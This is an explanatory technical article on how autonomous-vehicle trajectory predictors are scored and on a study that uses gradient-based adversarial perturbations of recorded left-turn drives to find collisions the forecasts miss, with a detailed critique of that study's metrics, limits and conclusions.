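# Collisions that trajectory forecasts miss: how failures of autonomous-vehicle prediction models are found and what they mean for safety assessment

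## How a driving system forecasts other road users, and how a forecast can miss a collision

Trajectory prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their motion so far. Software called the predictor produces one or more likely paths for each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian, and the automated vehicle plans its own path around them. Researchers call the automated vehicle the "ego vehicle" and the road user whose motion it forecasts the "target vehicle".

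Every forecast is off by some distance, and most of these errors do no harm. An error is dangerous when the forecast shows the target vehicle passing clear of the ego vehicle, or waiting for it, but the target vehicle's real path leads to a collision. This is called a false-negative collision, a term borrowed from medical testing, where a false negative is a negative result for a patient who is ill.

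### From sensors to steering

A classic driving system works in four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, usually placed on a detailed map. Prediction forecasts how each object will move. Planning chooses a path for the ego vehicle (the one the system drives), and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second with new sensor data.

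The forecasts from the second stage act as constraints on the planner in the third, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026). *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the same step as ruling out paths that lead to possible collisions. The planner can therefore still choose a path that no forecast crosses, even if a real car is about to cross it.

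A driving system forecasts where other road users will go, rather than only reacting to where they are now, because a moving car needs time and room to stop. In a simulation in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), an ego vehicle that forecast a neighbour's lane change responded about 2.5 seconds earlier than one that only reacted, and it avoided the collision that the reactive version had. Early braking also cut the peak deceleration by 31.5%, and steering aside cut it by 91%. These figures come from a few simulated scenes in which the forecast was useful, so they measure the benefit of a good forecast but not how often a predictor produces one.

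*Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) tested how far ahead a forecast has to reach. It gave a planner flawless forecasts of a pedestrian crossing the road and varied only their length, over 6,600 simulated runs at 30, 40 and 50 km/h. A horizon of 1.6 seconds was enough to prevent collisions. Horizons of 7 to 8 seconds gave the best travel times, and passenger comfort kept improving up to 15 seconds. Because the forecasts were perfect, 1.6 seconds is best read as a minimum for that situation. In practice, the length of the available recordings often determines the horizon. Among the public datasets used to train and compare predictors, Argoverse 1 has 3 seconds of future motion per scene, Argoverse 2 has 6 and the Waymo Open dataset has 8.

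Most predictors forecast each road user independently (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025), although the input for each forecast includes the past motion of everyone in the scene. This takes less computation and is easier to score, but the forecasts can conflict, for example by putting two cars in the same place at the same time. Joint predictors forecast all the road users at once, so each possible future is one consistent scene. Neither kind necessarily takes the ego vehicle's plan into account, even though other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does. Yao notes that running prediction before planning, with no feedback from planning to prediction, is known to make a vehicle overly cautious.

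Deployed systems don't fully separate these stages. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a design in which one decoder network both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the vehicle's own trajectory, which a separate layer then checks. Some newer systems have no separate predictor and use a single "end-to-end" network to go from sensor data to a driving path. Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on this approach, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Yao finds, however, that competitive end-to-end systems usually keep motion prediction as an intermediate task.

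### A left turn across the ego vehicle's path

One traffic situation serves as the example throughout. The ego vehicle drives straight towards an intersection. The driver of an oncoming car, the target vehicle, wants to turn left across the ego vehicle's lane, and no traffic light controls who goes first. The driver can turn in front of the ego vehicle or wait until it has passed.

Human drivers split almost evenly on this choice in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022). In a driving simulator, 16 people faced an oncoming car that appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, at a constant speed that would bring it to the intersection in 4, 5 or 6 seconds. The driver went first in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed. Larger gaps made going more likely, but if a predictor's only input is a car standing at the line, turning and waiting are both plausible forecasts. Those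 distances and times imply oncoming speeds between 54 and 135 km/h, and the upper end is far above city traffic. *Are you sure?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested 17 drivers with gaps of 70 or 90 metres and arrival times of 5.5 or 6.5 seconds, which imply lower speeds of about 39 to 59 km/h. Carrying out the turn took around 3 seconds.

In one case, the ego vehicle is 70 metres away and travelling at 46 km/h, so it will arrive in 5.5 seconds. If the target vehicle sets off at once, it clears the lane with about two seconds to spare. If its driver hesitates for two and a half seconds before setting off, it is still crossing the lane when the ego vehicle arrives.

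The ego vehicle can brake quite late and still stop before the crossing path. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 13.5 metres to stop, which at its current speed is the last 1.1 seconds of the approach. If it starts to brake half a second later than that, it reaches the crossing path at about 31 km/h. Schumann and colleagues, who built their experiment on recordings from the 2022 simulator study, therefore scored each forecast at the moment when the ego vehicle could only just stop in time.

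### Notation and error measures

Time is divided into steps of length Δt, with the present at t = 0. X is the target vehicle's observed past, the H positions x(t) from t = −H+1 to t = 0. Y is its real future, the positions y(t) from t = 1 to t = T, where T is the prediction horizon. The predictor uses X and the past motion of the other road users to produce K possible futures for the target vehicle, and ŷᵏ(t) is its position at step t in the k-th future. In the left-turn experiment, H and T are both 12 steps and Δt is 0.1 seconds, so the predictor uses 1.2 seconds of past motion to forecast the next 1.2 seconds.

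The usual way to score a forecast is by its distance in metres from what really happened. The average displacement error (ADE) takes the mean over all steps and all K futures:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{k}(t)-y(t)\rVert$$

ADE does not measure the direction of an error. A forecast that is off by a metre towards the automated vehicle scores the same as one that is off by a metre away from it. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, illustrate this with a car about to turn right beside an automated vehicle. Two forecasts are equally far from the car's true path, but only one would make the automated vehicle take evasive action. ADE also treats each road user as a single point, so it does not account for a vehicle's shape or heading, as Shridhar, Ma and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beelines*.

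The final displacement error (FDE) looks at the last step alone:

$$\mathrm{FDE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat y^{k}(T)-y(T)\rVert$$

Measuring error only at the end of the horizon leaves out everything before then. A forecast can place a turning car correctly at the last step and still be wrong about when the car crosses the ego vehicle's lane.

Averaging over several futures is harsh on a predictor that hedges. If the target vehicle may either turn or wait, a good set of forecasts contains both, and one of the two is bound to be far from the truth. Prediction competitions therefore often score only the best of the K futures:

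$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{1\le k\le K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{k}(t)-y(t)\rVert$$

The result is averaged over the road users in the scene, and K is commonly 1 or 6. minFDE is the equivalent measure for the last step. minADE doesn't measure the quality of the other K−1 futures or the probability that the predictor gave the best one. If one future in six has the car turning, and it does turn, the score is excellent even if the predictor rated that future very unlikely and the planner nearly ignored it. Shridhar and colleagues point out that minADE also doesn't penalize extra futures that never come true, and a planner may well brake for those.

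The miss rate turns distance into a yes-or-no question. Over N forecast cases, with a tolerance of 2 metres at the end of the horizon, it is

$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{1\le k\le K}\lVert \hat y_i^{k}(T)-y_i(T)\rVert>2\ \mathrm{m}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. Argoverse 2 uses this fixed radius; the Waymo Open dataset sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, which grow with speed. Within the tolerance, the size of the error no longer counts, and two metres is a lot beside a car. Suppose the turning car noses 1.5 metres into the ego vehicle's lane and stays there, while the forecast has it stopping at the line. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an ego vehicle 1.7 metres wide has 0.9 metres free on either side, so the two collide. The forecast is 1.5 metres out and does not count as a miss.

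The predicted collision rate is the only one of these measures in which the ego vehicle appears. Schumann and colleagues define it as the share of the K futures in which the outline of the target vehicle overlaps that of the ego vehicle at some step:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{pred}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{1\le t\le T}\,c\big(\hat y^{k}(t),\,y_{\mathrm{ego}}(t)\big)$$

Here c is 1 if the two outlines overlap and 0 otherwise, and y_ego(t) is the ego vehicle's real position. The formula does not use the target vehicle's real path, so the rate can be zero either because the forecast correctly shows no collision or because it misses one. The term "collision rate" also has other meanings. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) define it in *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* as the percentage of samples with at least one collision between a forecast road user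 and its neighbours. Yao uses it for collisions among the forecast road users within a scene, to check whether a joint forecast is plausible. A low rate is desirable in Yao's sense, but in the left-turn example it may mean that the forecast missed a collision.

### Late braking and needless braking

To find a missed collision, one applies the same overlap test to the target vehicle's real path, y(t), and compares the result with the forecast. If the ego vehicle stops in response to a correct warning, no collision happens and the warning looks false afterwards. The comparison therefore has to hold the ego vehicle's path fixed and test whether the two vehicles would have collided if it had carried on as it was going. This comparison has four possible outcomes.

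| If the ego vehicle carries on | Forecast shows a collision | Forecast shows no collision |
|---|---|---|
| The real paths collide | Correct warning: it brakes while there is room | False-negative collision: it brakes late or not at all |
| The real paths do not collide | False-positive collision: it brakes or swerves needlessly | Correct all-clear: it drives on |

A false negative is far more harmful than a false positive. In the left turn, a false positive makes the ego vehicle stop for a car that was going to wait. The stop jolts its passengers, slows the traffic behind, and may cause a driver following too closely to hit the vehicle from behind. A false negative at the last possible moment makes the ego vehicle hit the side of the turning car. Shridhar and colleagues describe this contrast using recall and precision, two terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the space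 a road user will actually occupy that the forecast covered, and low recall is a safety problem. Precision is the share of the forecast space that turns out to be occupied. Low precision is mainly a comfort problem, but a vehicle that expects obstacles everywhere may end up unable to move, so a system can't simply forecast a collision whenever one is conceivable.

With K futures there is also no sharp line between forecasting a collision and not forecasting one. If 3 of 100 futures have the car turning into the ego vehicle's path, someone has to decide whether 3% is enough to brake for. A simple calculation shows how the costs bear on this. Let p be the probability of a collision, M the cost of a missed one and B the cost of braking for nothing, and assume that braking now prevents the collision. Braking is then the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1−p)B, that is, when

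$$p>\frac{B}{B+M}$$

If a missed collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. The true ratio is surely higher when people may be badly hurt. Six equally likely futures cannot represent a risk as small as 1%, because the lowest share above zero is one in six. Schumann and colleagues drew 100 futures. Even with that many, the rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the predictor gives the dangerous turn zero probability, the car will not stop for it at any threshold.

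### Fixed recordings and simulated driving

All the measures above are used in open-loop evaluation, where the predictor receives the past from a recording and its output is compared with the future from the same recording. The outputs of the predictor and the planner do not affect what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle. In closed-loop evaluation, the driving system steers a simulated vehicle, the other road users may respond to it, and each new forecast starts from a situation that earlier forecasts helped to create.

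In the left-turn example, an open-loop test can establish that the forecast made 1.1 seconds before the crossing missed a collision, but not that the ego vehicle would have crashed. The system would have made another forecast a tenth of a second later. If that one had been correct, the car might have braked hard enough to make the impact slight or to let the turning car get clear. Errors can also grow in a closed loop. A wrong forecast that is harmless by itself may lead the planner to speed up, so that the ego vehicle reaches the intersection just as the other car sets off.

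Open-loop tests need few resources and run every predictor on the same scenes. Closed-loop results are more relevant to driving on the road, but they measure the whole system. Shridhar and colleagues note that the choice of planner can affect these results, which makes the predictor's contribution to a crash hard to isolate. The results also depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are. If those drivers always give way, the ego vehicle will look safer than it is.

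Both methods need situations in which a collision is possible, but ordinary recordings contain few, and collecting enough on the road takes an enormous amount of driving. Hagenus and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity". Researchers who study false-negative collisions therefore often construct the colliding paths themselves, starting from recorded drives that ended safely.

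## Searching by optimisation for collisions that the forecast misses

Schumann and colleagues wrote a program that turns recorded drives into false-negative collisions. It changes the target vehicle's acceleration and steering a little at a time, so that the vehicle hits the ego vehicle while the forecast changes little.

Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, as if the other driver were an opponent trying to fool the predictor. Imagining an opponent with full knowledge of the predictor is a convenient way to look for its weaknesses, whether or not many such drivers exist.

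In at least 70% of the altered drives, the target vehicle hit the ego vehicle, while only about 2% of the forecast futures showed a collision. These figures depend on what the program could change and when, so they don't measure the share of collisions that the predictor misses in traffic.

### Altering the controls instead of the positions

A recorded drive is a list of positions, one for every tenth of a second. The simplest attack shifts those positions directly, but this soon produces motion that no car can perform. Moving a single point forward by 10 centimetres changes the car's speed by 1 metre per second within one time step, an acceleration of 10 m/s². This is about as hard as the best emergency stop, and the next step needs twice as much in the opposite direction.

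Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *AdvDO* by altering the control inputs (the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel) and computing the positions from them with a model of the vehicle. Schumann and colleagues adopted the idea and extended it from the target vehicle's past motion to its future motion.

Two numbers per time step describe the controls. One is the acceleration a along the direction of travel. The other is the curvature κ of the path, which is one divided by the turning radius. Let v be the speed, θ the heading and (p₁, p₂) the position, with "next" marking the values one time step later. The vehicle model is then

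$$\begin{aligned} v_{\text{next}}&=v+a\,\Delta t\\ \theta_{\text{next}}&=\theta+\kappa v\,\Delta t\\ (p_1,p_2)_{\text{next}}&=(p_1,p_2)+v_{\text{next}}\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta_{\text{next}},\,\sin\theta_{\text{next}}) \end{aligned}$$

In the second line the speed multiplies the curvature, so steering has no effect on a car that stands still.

Solving the same equations for a and κ gives the controls that produced a recorded drive. Many datasets contain only positions, so the program derives speed and heading from successive points and assumes that both were constant over the first two steps. If the direction of motion changes by more than 90 degrees from one step to the next, the program assumes that the car has switched between driving forwards and reversing, because a forward turn that sharp would need an impossible curvature.

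With 12 past and 12 future positions, there are 11 control steps before the forecast and 12 after it. Each step has an acceleration and a curvature, which makes 46 numbers. The program adds a perturbation, initially zero, to each number and adjusts the perturbations over 100 rounds.

In each round, the attack runs the vehicle model forward from the recorded starting state to produce an altered past and an altered future. It feeds the altered past to the predictor, which returns 100 forecast futures. From these forecasts and the ego vehicle's path, it computes a loss, a single number that is lower the better the attack works. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each of the 46 numbers. This requires differentiating through the predictor's neural network, which makes this a white-box test. A black-box test can only try inputs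 and observe outputs, and Schumann and colleagues describe that kind of search as potentially slow and unreliable.

The update rule is projected gradient descent. If δ stands for all the perturbations, α for the step size, 𝓛 for the loss and C for the set of permitted values, round m consists of

$$\hat\delta=\delta^{m-1}-\alpha\,\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal L,\qquad \delta^{m}=\arg\min_{z\in C}\lVert z-\hat\delta\rVert$$

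The formula on the left moves the perturbations in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula on the right is the projection, which replaces the result with the nearest permitted one. Here C only sets a minimum and a maximum for each number, so the projection resets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. The step size starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 1% per round. Hagenus (2024) adds in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, the Delft master's thesis behind the paper, that the step for accelerations is forty times the step for curvatures, matching the ratio of their limits.

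Those limits are

$$|\delta_a|\le 2\ \mathrm{m/s^2},\quad |\delta_\kappa|\le 0.05\ \mathrm{m^{-1}},\quad a_{\min}\le a+\delta_a\le a_{\max},\quad |\kappa+\delta_\kappa|\le 0.2\ \mathrm{m^{-1}}$$

A change in curvature of 0.05 per metre bends a straight path into a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and 0.2 per metre gives a radius of 5 metres, about the tightest turn an ordinary car can make. The outer limits on acceleration are the most extreme values in the dataset, which includes several crashes. These limits are therefore loose, and the limit of 2 m/s² around the recorded value is usually the one that restricts acceleration.

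All these limits apply to each time step separately, so the altered acceleration may swing from 2 m/s² below the recorded value to 2 m/s² above it within a tenth of a second. Sideways acceleration, which is v²κ, also has no limit. At 8 m/s, the largest permitted curvature would require 12.8 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can sustain. The altered drives are far closer to real driving than drives with shifted positions, but the limits alone don't guarantee that a real car could follow all of them.

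Small changes in the controls add up over time, so the program also needs a way to keep the car near its recorded path. It uses a logarithmic barrier, an extra cost for every altered position that lies at a distance d from the recording:

$$\ell(d)=-\ln(d_{\max}-d),\qquad d_{\max}=0.9\ \mathrm{m}$$

The cost is 0.1 when the distance d is zero, 0.9 at 0.5 metres and 4.6 at 0.89 metres. It grows without bound as d approaches 0.9 metres, which is the free room on either side of a car in the middle of its lane. If an update would push d past 0.9 metres, the program keeps halving the step until it no longer does.

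Schumann and colleagues measure d in two ways. The "time-specific" version is the distance between the altered and recorded positions at the same moment. The "time-trajectory-specific" version is the shortest distance from the altered position to the recorded path, which lets the car run a little ahead or behind. This version also limits the same-moment distance at the instant of the forecast.

### A loss that rewards a concealed collision

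Most earlier attacks tried to make the forecast as inaccurate as possible, or to make it show a collision that wasn't coming. To find missed collisions, Schumann and colleagues needed a loss that falls when the real path leads to a crash and the forecast does not change. With the barrier left out, it reads

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FNC}}=\min_{1\le t\le T}\lVert \tilde y(t)-y_{\mathrm{ego}}(t)\rVert+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar y'(t)-\bar y(t)\rVert$$

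Here ỹ(t) is the target vehicle's altered real position, ȳ(t) is the average of the 100 futures that the predictor forecasts from the recorded past, and ȳ′(t) is the same average for the altered past. The first term, the collision term, is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the horizon. The second, the concealment term, is how far the alteration moves the average forecast.

The equation printed in the May 2025 version of the paper is different, almost certainly because of a misprint. Its collision term contains a forecast position of the target vehicle where the altered real position belongs, so it would reward a forecast that shows a collision, the opposite of the attack's purpose. Schumann and colleagues explain below the equation that the term is meant to create a future that "seeks a collision", and Hagenus's thesis gives it in that form. The results also suggest a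 misprint, because most of the real paths ended in a collision with the ego vehicle, and optimising the printed formula would not have steered them there.

In the correct formula, the forecast depends only on the altered past, because the predictor has no access to the future. The 24 future controls therefore affect only the collision term. The paper's appendix derives that the gradient for these controls contains no contribution from the predictor.

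The program can therefore lower the loss easily by changing the past very little, which keeps the concealment term near zero, and using the future controls to drive the car into the ego vehicle. The barrier on past positions also discourages changes to the past. The program can succeed without finding a past that misleads the predictor, as long as the driver does something new just after the forecast.

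### One intersection, and mostly waiting cars

Schumann and colleagues ran the search on one predictor, Trajectron++, a widely used model from 2020. It forecasts control inputs and converts them into positions, so a vehicle could drive any trajectory it predicts. They trained it on the left-turn recordings from the driving simulator and on nuScenes, a larger public dataset of real city traffic, because a model trained only on cars turning left or waiting would have predicted other behaviour poorly. Hagenus reports that training on both datasets made forecasts for the simulator scenes less accurate, and that adding a road map reduced accuracy further.

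The paper describes the test set as 1,024 left-turn trajectories by 16 drivers. Hagenus's thesis has the same values in its results table, so the two works evidently describe the same run. According to the thesis, the margin between the two vehicles ranged from 5 to 80 metres in the original recordings, a spread that could have made the gradients explode during the search. Hagenus therefore kept only the scenes in which the ego vehicle was about to reach the intersection and the target vehicle had not yet entered it. That left 53 drives with a left turn and 973 in which the target vehicle stood still. Hagenus lists this imbalance as a limitation that makes it hard to judge the attacks across the whole dataset, but the May 2025 paper does not mention it.

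These are the results for the version that alters controls:

| | Recorded drives | Altered, time-specific limit | Altered, time-trajectory-specific limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paths that collide | not reported | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Forecast futures that show a collision | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ADE against the recorded future | 0.115 m | 0.123 m | 0.105 m |
| FDE against the recorded future | 0.283 m | 0.222 m | 0.198 m |
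| Largest shift of the past, averaged over drives | none | 7.4 cm | 5.2 cm |
| Average size of acceleration in the past | 0.510 m/s² | 0.845 m/s² | 0.855 m/s² |

The two position-based attacks that Schumann and colleagues ran for comparison reached 71% to 74% collisions, though with motions that no car could perform.

For the top row, Schumann and colleagues introduced a new measure. It applies the outline test to the altered real path instead of the forecast:

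$$\mathrm{CR}_{\mathrm{FNC}}=\max_{1\le t\le T}c\big(\tilde y(t),\,y_{\mathrm{ego}}(t)\big)$$

This metric is 1 for a drive that ends in a collision and 0 for one that doesn't, and the table shows its average. There is no value for the recorded drives, but it must have been low. The forecasts for those drives were off by about 12 centimetres on average and only 1.5% of them overlapped the ego vehicle, so few of the real paths can have overlapped it. The search therefore created most of the collisions.

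The breakdown in the thesis shows that the 72.3% collision rate mainly describes waiting cars that set off. The rate amounts to roughly 742 of the 1,026 drives. Between 689 (71%) and 742 (76%) of the waiting cars must have collided, depending on how many of the 53 cars that were already turning did. The collision rate among those turning cars could have been anything from zero to 100%.

The displacement errors also need careful interpretation, because Schumann and colleagues measured ADE and FDE against the recorded future, in which the driver waits or turns safely, not the altered one with the collision. A low value means that the forecast still resembles the harmless original. If the predictor had foreseen the collision, its ADE would have gone up. An error of 10 centimetres, which would be an excellent score in an ordinary benchmark, is therefore a sign here that the attack worked.

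The average error of 0.115 metres for the recorded drives is also a poor measure of how well the predictor handles a left turn, because 95% of the cars stood still and a stationary car is easy to forecast. The average error for the turning cars would be 2.2 metres if the forecasts for the stationary cars were perfect, so the true figure is somewhere below that. In the one left turn that Hagenus plots, the predictor misjudged both the curvature and the acceleration even without a perturbation. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports an unperturbed ADE of 0.473 metres, four times as high, for the same predictor on recordings from the same simulator study. The selection of drives or the training must have made a large difference.

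The acceleration figures cover only the 1.2 seconds before the forecast. Schumann and colleagues use them, along with an average curvature that stayed at 0.006 per metre, to argue that a real vehicle could carry out the attack. This is convincing for the motion before the forecast, but they report no such figures for the part of the drive that contains the collision, only the limits on each control step.

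### How far a car can get in 1.2 seconds

Since the future controls did most of the work, the limits on them determine what the search could achieve. Over a time τ, an extra acceleration δₐ shifts a car lengthwise by

$$\Delta s=\tfrac12\,\delta_a\,\tau^2=\tfrac12\times 2\times 1.2^2\approx 1.4\ \mathrm{m}$$

and an extra curvature shifts a car with speed v sideways by about

$$\Delta n\approx\tfrac12\,v^2\,\delta_\kappa\,\tau^2=\tfrac12\times 8^2\times 0.05\times 1.2^2\approx 2.3\ \mathrm{m}$$

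for a car at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. (The program's stepwise vehicle model gives 1.56 metres lengthwise, because it applies each change of speed to the whole of the time step.) The sideways shift falls quickly with speed. It is 0.6 metres at 4 m/s and nothing at all for a car that stands still.

So for most of the drives, only the 1.4 metres matters. When the ego vehicle drives in the middle of its lane, it has 0.9 metres free on the side where a car is waiting to turn left. If the waiting car's nose is exactly at the edge of the lane and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers those 0.9 metres in 0.95 seconds. A car waiting up to half a metre further back can still reach the ego vehicle within the horizon. Over 70% of the waiting cars collided, so most drivers in the simulator had presumably stopped about that close to the lane or were still rolling towards it.

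People normally pull away from traffic lights at about this rate. An acceleration of 2 m/s² takes a car to about 9 km/h after 1.2 seconds and to 50 km/h after seven. The search mostly constructed a driver who waits at the line and pulls out just as the other car arrives. Drivers sometimes overlook an oncoming car, so this hazard is worth testing for, even if it has little to do with deception.

The same 2 m/s² can slow a car that is already turning, leaving it 1.4 metres short of where it would have been, perhaps with its tail still in the ego vehicle's lane. At 8 m/s, the car could also swing sideways by 2.3 metres, well beyond the 0.9-metre limit meant to keep an altered car in its lane.

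The program could do this because the false-negative attack has no position limit on the future path. The results table in the May 2025 paper lists none for these rows. The thesis lists a constraint in the corresponding column, but its formulas show that this is the concealment term, which acts on the forecast and doesn't restrict the car's real path. In the other attacks, the future path must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded one, which keeps the manoeuvre the same, so a driver who turned left in the recording still turns left in the altered version. Schumann and colleagues call this preserving the tactical behaviour, and it is one of their main arguments that the method is realistic. The false-negative attack changes the manoeuvre, since a driver who had decided to wait now decides to go.

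The ego vehicle did not react either, because the loss and the collision measure both use its recorded path, at constant speed. The predictor might well have detected the waiting car's movement in one of its next few forecasts, since half a second after setting off at 2 m/s², the car has moved 25 centimetres and is travelling at 1 m/s. Schumann and colleagues stress that the forecast failed just 1.2 seconds before the possible impact, which leaves little or no time to correct it. They are right that even half a second's delay matters at the last braking point, but the experiment did not measure how long the predictor would have taken to detect the movement.

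### Whether any predictor could have foreseen it

Two drivers waiting to turn left may move in exactly the same way for 1.2 seconds before one sets off and the other keeps waiting. The predictor receives the same input for both, so it produces the same forecast. If that forecast is a single path, it must be wrong for at least one of them, however good the predictor is.

The altered drives come close to this situation. In the average drive, past positions moved by at most 5 to 7 centimetres, while the future changed from a safe wait to a crash. To forecast a collision from the altered past, a predictor would have had to either forecast one from the recorded past too or react very strongly to a few centimetres. A collision forecast in the recorded drives would nearly always have been a false alarm.

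A predictor with 100 futures can do better than choose one path, because it can show the car waiting in some futures and setting off in others. The usual standard for how many there should be of each is calibration, which means that an event happens in 2% of the cases to which the predictor gives a probability of 2%. For a waiting car, the share of colliding futures should therefore match the share of drivers in that position who pull out in front of an oncoming car at the last moment. Such crashes were rare in the simulator recordings, so a forecast of 1% or 2% may well have been about right.

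The search makes even a calibrated predictor look bad. Suppose that 1,000 drivers wait at the line, 10 of them pull out, and the predictor gives each one a 1% probability of doing so. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A program then rewrites the drives so that 720 drivers pull out, while barely changing what they did beforehand. The forecasts stay at about 1%, and the predictor appears to have missed nearly all of these cases because the search has made a rare outcome common.

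If this objection is right, the result can't be used to distinguish a bad predictor from a good one, so the predictor may still be at fault. There are also some reasons to think the objection has limits.

One is that the past did change a little. The average size of the acceleration rose by about 0.34 m/s². If all of that was forward acceleration, then by the time of the forecast the car was moving about 0.4 m/s faster than in the recording. An attentive driver might notice a waiting car beginning to creep at walking pace or less, and a good predictor should perhaps give more weight to the possibility that it is setting off. The share of colliding futures did rise, from 1.5% to 1.8%, but we can't tell from the published averages whether a larger rise would have been justified. The extra acceleration may equally well have gone back and forth and cancelled out, leaving little to notice.

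Calibration also depends on the traffic. Sixteen people in a simulator, who knew that nobody could get hurt and who met the same intersection repeatedly, are a poor basis for estimating how often drivers on real roads pull out too late. A predictor calibrated for the simulator can be far too confident in a city where more drivers misjudge the gap. For a rare event with terrible consequences, the difference between a probability of 1% and one of zero matters a great deal, but it barely changes average error scores.

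In a well-calibrated forecast for a waiting car, most of the predicted futures would show it continuing to wait. A few would show it creeping forward or setting off, in proportion to how often drivers do so with that gap and that speed of oncoming traffic. That share would rise steeply as soon as the car began to roll. This last property is probably the most important for safety, but the experiment cannot test it because it contains only one forecast per drive, made before the decisive movement began.

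### Two futures in a hundred

Schumann and colleagues conclude that the predictor did not predict a collision course for the altered cars. On average, 72.3% of the real paths collided and 1.8% of the forecast futures did, but the paper does not count the drives that ended in a collision when the forecast showed none. If every colliding future belonged to a drive that ended in a collision, the average share of colliding futures in those drives would be 1.8 divided by 0.723, or about 2.5%. This is a rough upper bound, and it is low enough that the conclusion holds on average.

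An average of two in a hundred could mean that nearly every drive had one, two or three futures with a collision, or that 98 drives out of a hundred had none and all the futures collided in the other two. The second pattern is quite possible because the dataset includes some recordings of real crashes, which a predictor might forecast with confidence. A histogram of the share of colliding futures in each drive would show how the collisions were distributed.

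Whether a planner takes an unlikely collision into account depends on how it uses the forecast. Suppose the forecast assigns a collision a probability of exactly 2% in every drive. A planner that draws 100 futures will draw no collision in 13% of drives (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), and one that draws six will draw none in 89%. A planner that groups similar futures and considers only the few most likely groups will almost always leave out the collision.

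A planner that does take account of a 2% risk, with the 1% threshold from the earlier example, would brake for the altered drives at 1.8%, but also for the recorded ones at 1.5%, nearly all of which were safe. The forecast barely distinguishes the two because their pasts were so similar that it could hardly separate them. If instead the warnings are concentrated in a few drives, the planner brakes hard in those and drives on in the rest, including most of the ones that end in a collision.

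A better single forecast would fix neither pattern. An autonomous vehicle could slow down, regardless of the forecast, whenever a waiting car is close enough to reach the vehicle's lane in the time the vehicle needs to stop. But at the simulator's intersection, that would mean slowing down for most waiting cars, the overcautious driving that prediction is supposed to prevent.

### Other predictors and tests that would settle the question

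The *ACM Journal on Autonomous Transportation Systems* published the study in 2026 as *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models via Future State Perturbation*. According to the abstract, Schumann and colleagues this time tested two predictors on several datasets and again found significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates. The abstract gives no separate figure for missed collisions.

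Like the journal version, the 2026 smoothing study uses both the left turns and rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. In the roundabout scenes, the target vehicle tries to enter in front of an ego vehicle that is already on the roundabout. The two predictors are Trajectron++ and a newer model called ADAPT. The attacks maximise ADE, so they show how far a forecast can go wrong, not how often it misses a collision. In *STEP*, a platform for comparing predictors under identical conditions, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) also found current models vulnerable to attacks by other road users and to data that differ from their training data.

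Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues describe attacks on trajectory predictors as remarkably transferable: a perturbation computed against one predictor often works against another trained on similar data. This is worrying because an attacker would not need access to the real system. For missed collisions of the kind found here, we would expect attacks to transfer, because if the past has hardly changed, a second predictor has no more information about the collision than the first.

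A few additions to the experiment would show how much of the 72.3% is due to the predictor. The simplest and most useful would be to freeze the past controls and let the program alter only the future. The predictor would then receive exactly the recorded input, with no new information about any collision. If the rate stayed near 72%, as the structure of the loss suggests it would, then perturbing the past contributed almost nothing. If it dropped sharply, the altered pasts did cause forecast errors, and the original reading of the result would have much stronger support.

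Restoring the 0.9-metre limit on the future path would restrict the search to drivers who stick to their manoeuvre. A stationary car could then move no more than about 0.9 metres, and the collision rate among waiting cars would probably fall sharply. Separate results for the 53 turning cars would show whether the attack works in the situation the paper describes. Schumann and colleagues suggest tighter limits on the controls, based on what most drivers in the data do rather than on the most extreme values.

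The other gap is time, which one could measure by letting the colliding drive continue, making a new forecast at every step, and recording how long the predictor takes to give the collision a substantial probability. For comparison, people watching the same scene could press a button when they think the car is setting off. A delay of half a second relative to these viewers would be a weakness that matters on the road, but if the predictor reacts as fast as they do, it was probably never at fault.

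## Experiments that maximise forecasting error, and the dispute over realism

Unlike the false-negative search, which aimed to leave the forecast almost unchanged, most experiments on predictors look for the slight change to a vehicle's past trajectory that moves the forecast furthest from what the vehicle did next. Studies since 2022 have doubled or tripled the average error this way, some with very little access to the predictor.

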